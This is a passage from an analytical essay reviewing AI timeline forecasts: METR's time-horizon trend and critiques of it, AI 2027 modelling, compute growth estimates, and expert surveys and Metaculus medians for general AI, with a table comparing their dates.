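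Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to score them. He compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where he finds that horizons are much shorter and grow more slowly.

OpenAI's figures support Naam on the length of the horizon but are less clear about its growth. If agents finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks alone, their 50 percent horizon on that work is a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of a working week. In March agents completed 23 percent of two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. The horizon at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. It would have nearly quadrupled if it followed METR's trend, and it may have. Naam bases his conclusion about growth on the tasks agents complete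 80 percent of the time, where reliability matters more.

METR's new tasks also included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks are closer to deep comprehension than anything else in METR's tests, because they require judging whether a question is worth asking or an argument makes sense. One update can't show whether this gap is closing.

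The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on the same measurements. It has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the horizon. Their model extends the horizon until AI can take over the coding at a leading company, then estimates how much that would speed up research. In November Mowshowitz judged that acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

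Genewein and colleagues extrapolate trends in the inputs to AI instead of its results. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplying these and rounding down gives about tenfold growth a year in "effective" compute, or ten-billion-fold in a decade if every trend holds. They think it quite possible that the trends won't last that long.

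All of these extrapolations include new ideas in the trend. METR's curve since 2024 includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it assumes that ideas of that size will keep coming whenever they are needed. Alexander defends this assumption by arguing that a new paradigm would probably start where language models stop and continue at the same speed. That could happen, but if the missing ability barely affects scores on checkable tasks, the curve could keep rising for years before anyone finds the idea that would provide it.

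### Asking people for a date

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. The median answer for when all occupations would be fully automatable was 2116.

The 69-year gap is strange, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time firms need to deploy the technology. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so much of the gap must come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also note that different phrasings of the same definition can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Dates this sensitive to wording can't be precise to within a decade. The survey also predates reasoning models.

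Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and update forecasts, has more recent figures. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", with over 1,800 forecasters on each question. The weaker system has to pass a fixed set of tests, including a version of the Winograd schemas. The stronger one must also assemble a complicated model car. As recently as 2020, the forecast dates for questions like these were decades away.

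The most cautious forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80 percent, so someone who gave both of their median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and would reach 50 percent some years later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

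| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | one system passes a fixed set of tests |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | one system passes harder tests, including a physical one |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2047 | machines can do each task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
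| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2116 | machines can do each occupation better and more cheaply than workers |

Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, forecasting sites and computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, but the methods are less independent than that suggests. People who answer surveys and submit forecasts have also seen METR's chart, so a shared misreading of it would move all the dates together. Different definitions don't explain all the remaining disagreement. According to the review, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

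Each of these medians includes the possibility of a missing idea, but doesn't show it separately. A researcher who answers 2047 may expect a new architecture in 2035 followed by years of development, or no new architecture and slow growth in computing power. Judging by the AAAI's survey, many experts expect the first. Survey designers could tell these views apart by also asking respondents how likely existing methods are to be enough, and what date they would give if those methods aren't.

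Some of these surveys use definitions closer to comprehension than others, though none includes a question about it. A professional who can't recognise a senseless request or cope with an unfamiliar case won't stay among the best tenth in law or medicine for long. AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in every such occupation would therefore almost certainly have deep comprehension, and could have had it for years before mastering the last one. Experts who answer 2050 may thus expect deep comprehension earlier. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI could instead be too early for deep comprehension, because a system might pass a fixed list of familiar tests and still fail on less familiar problems.
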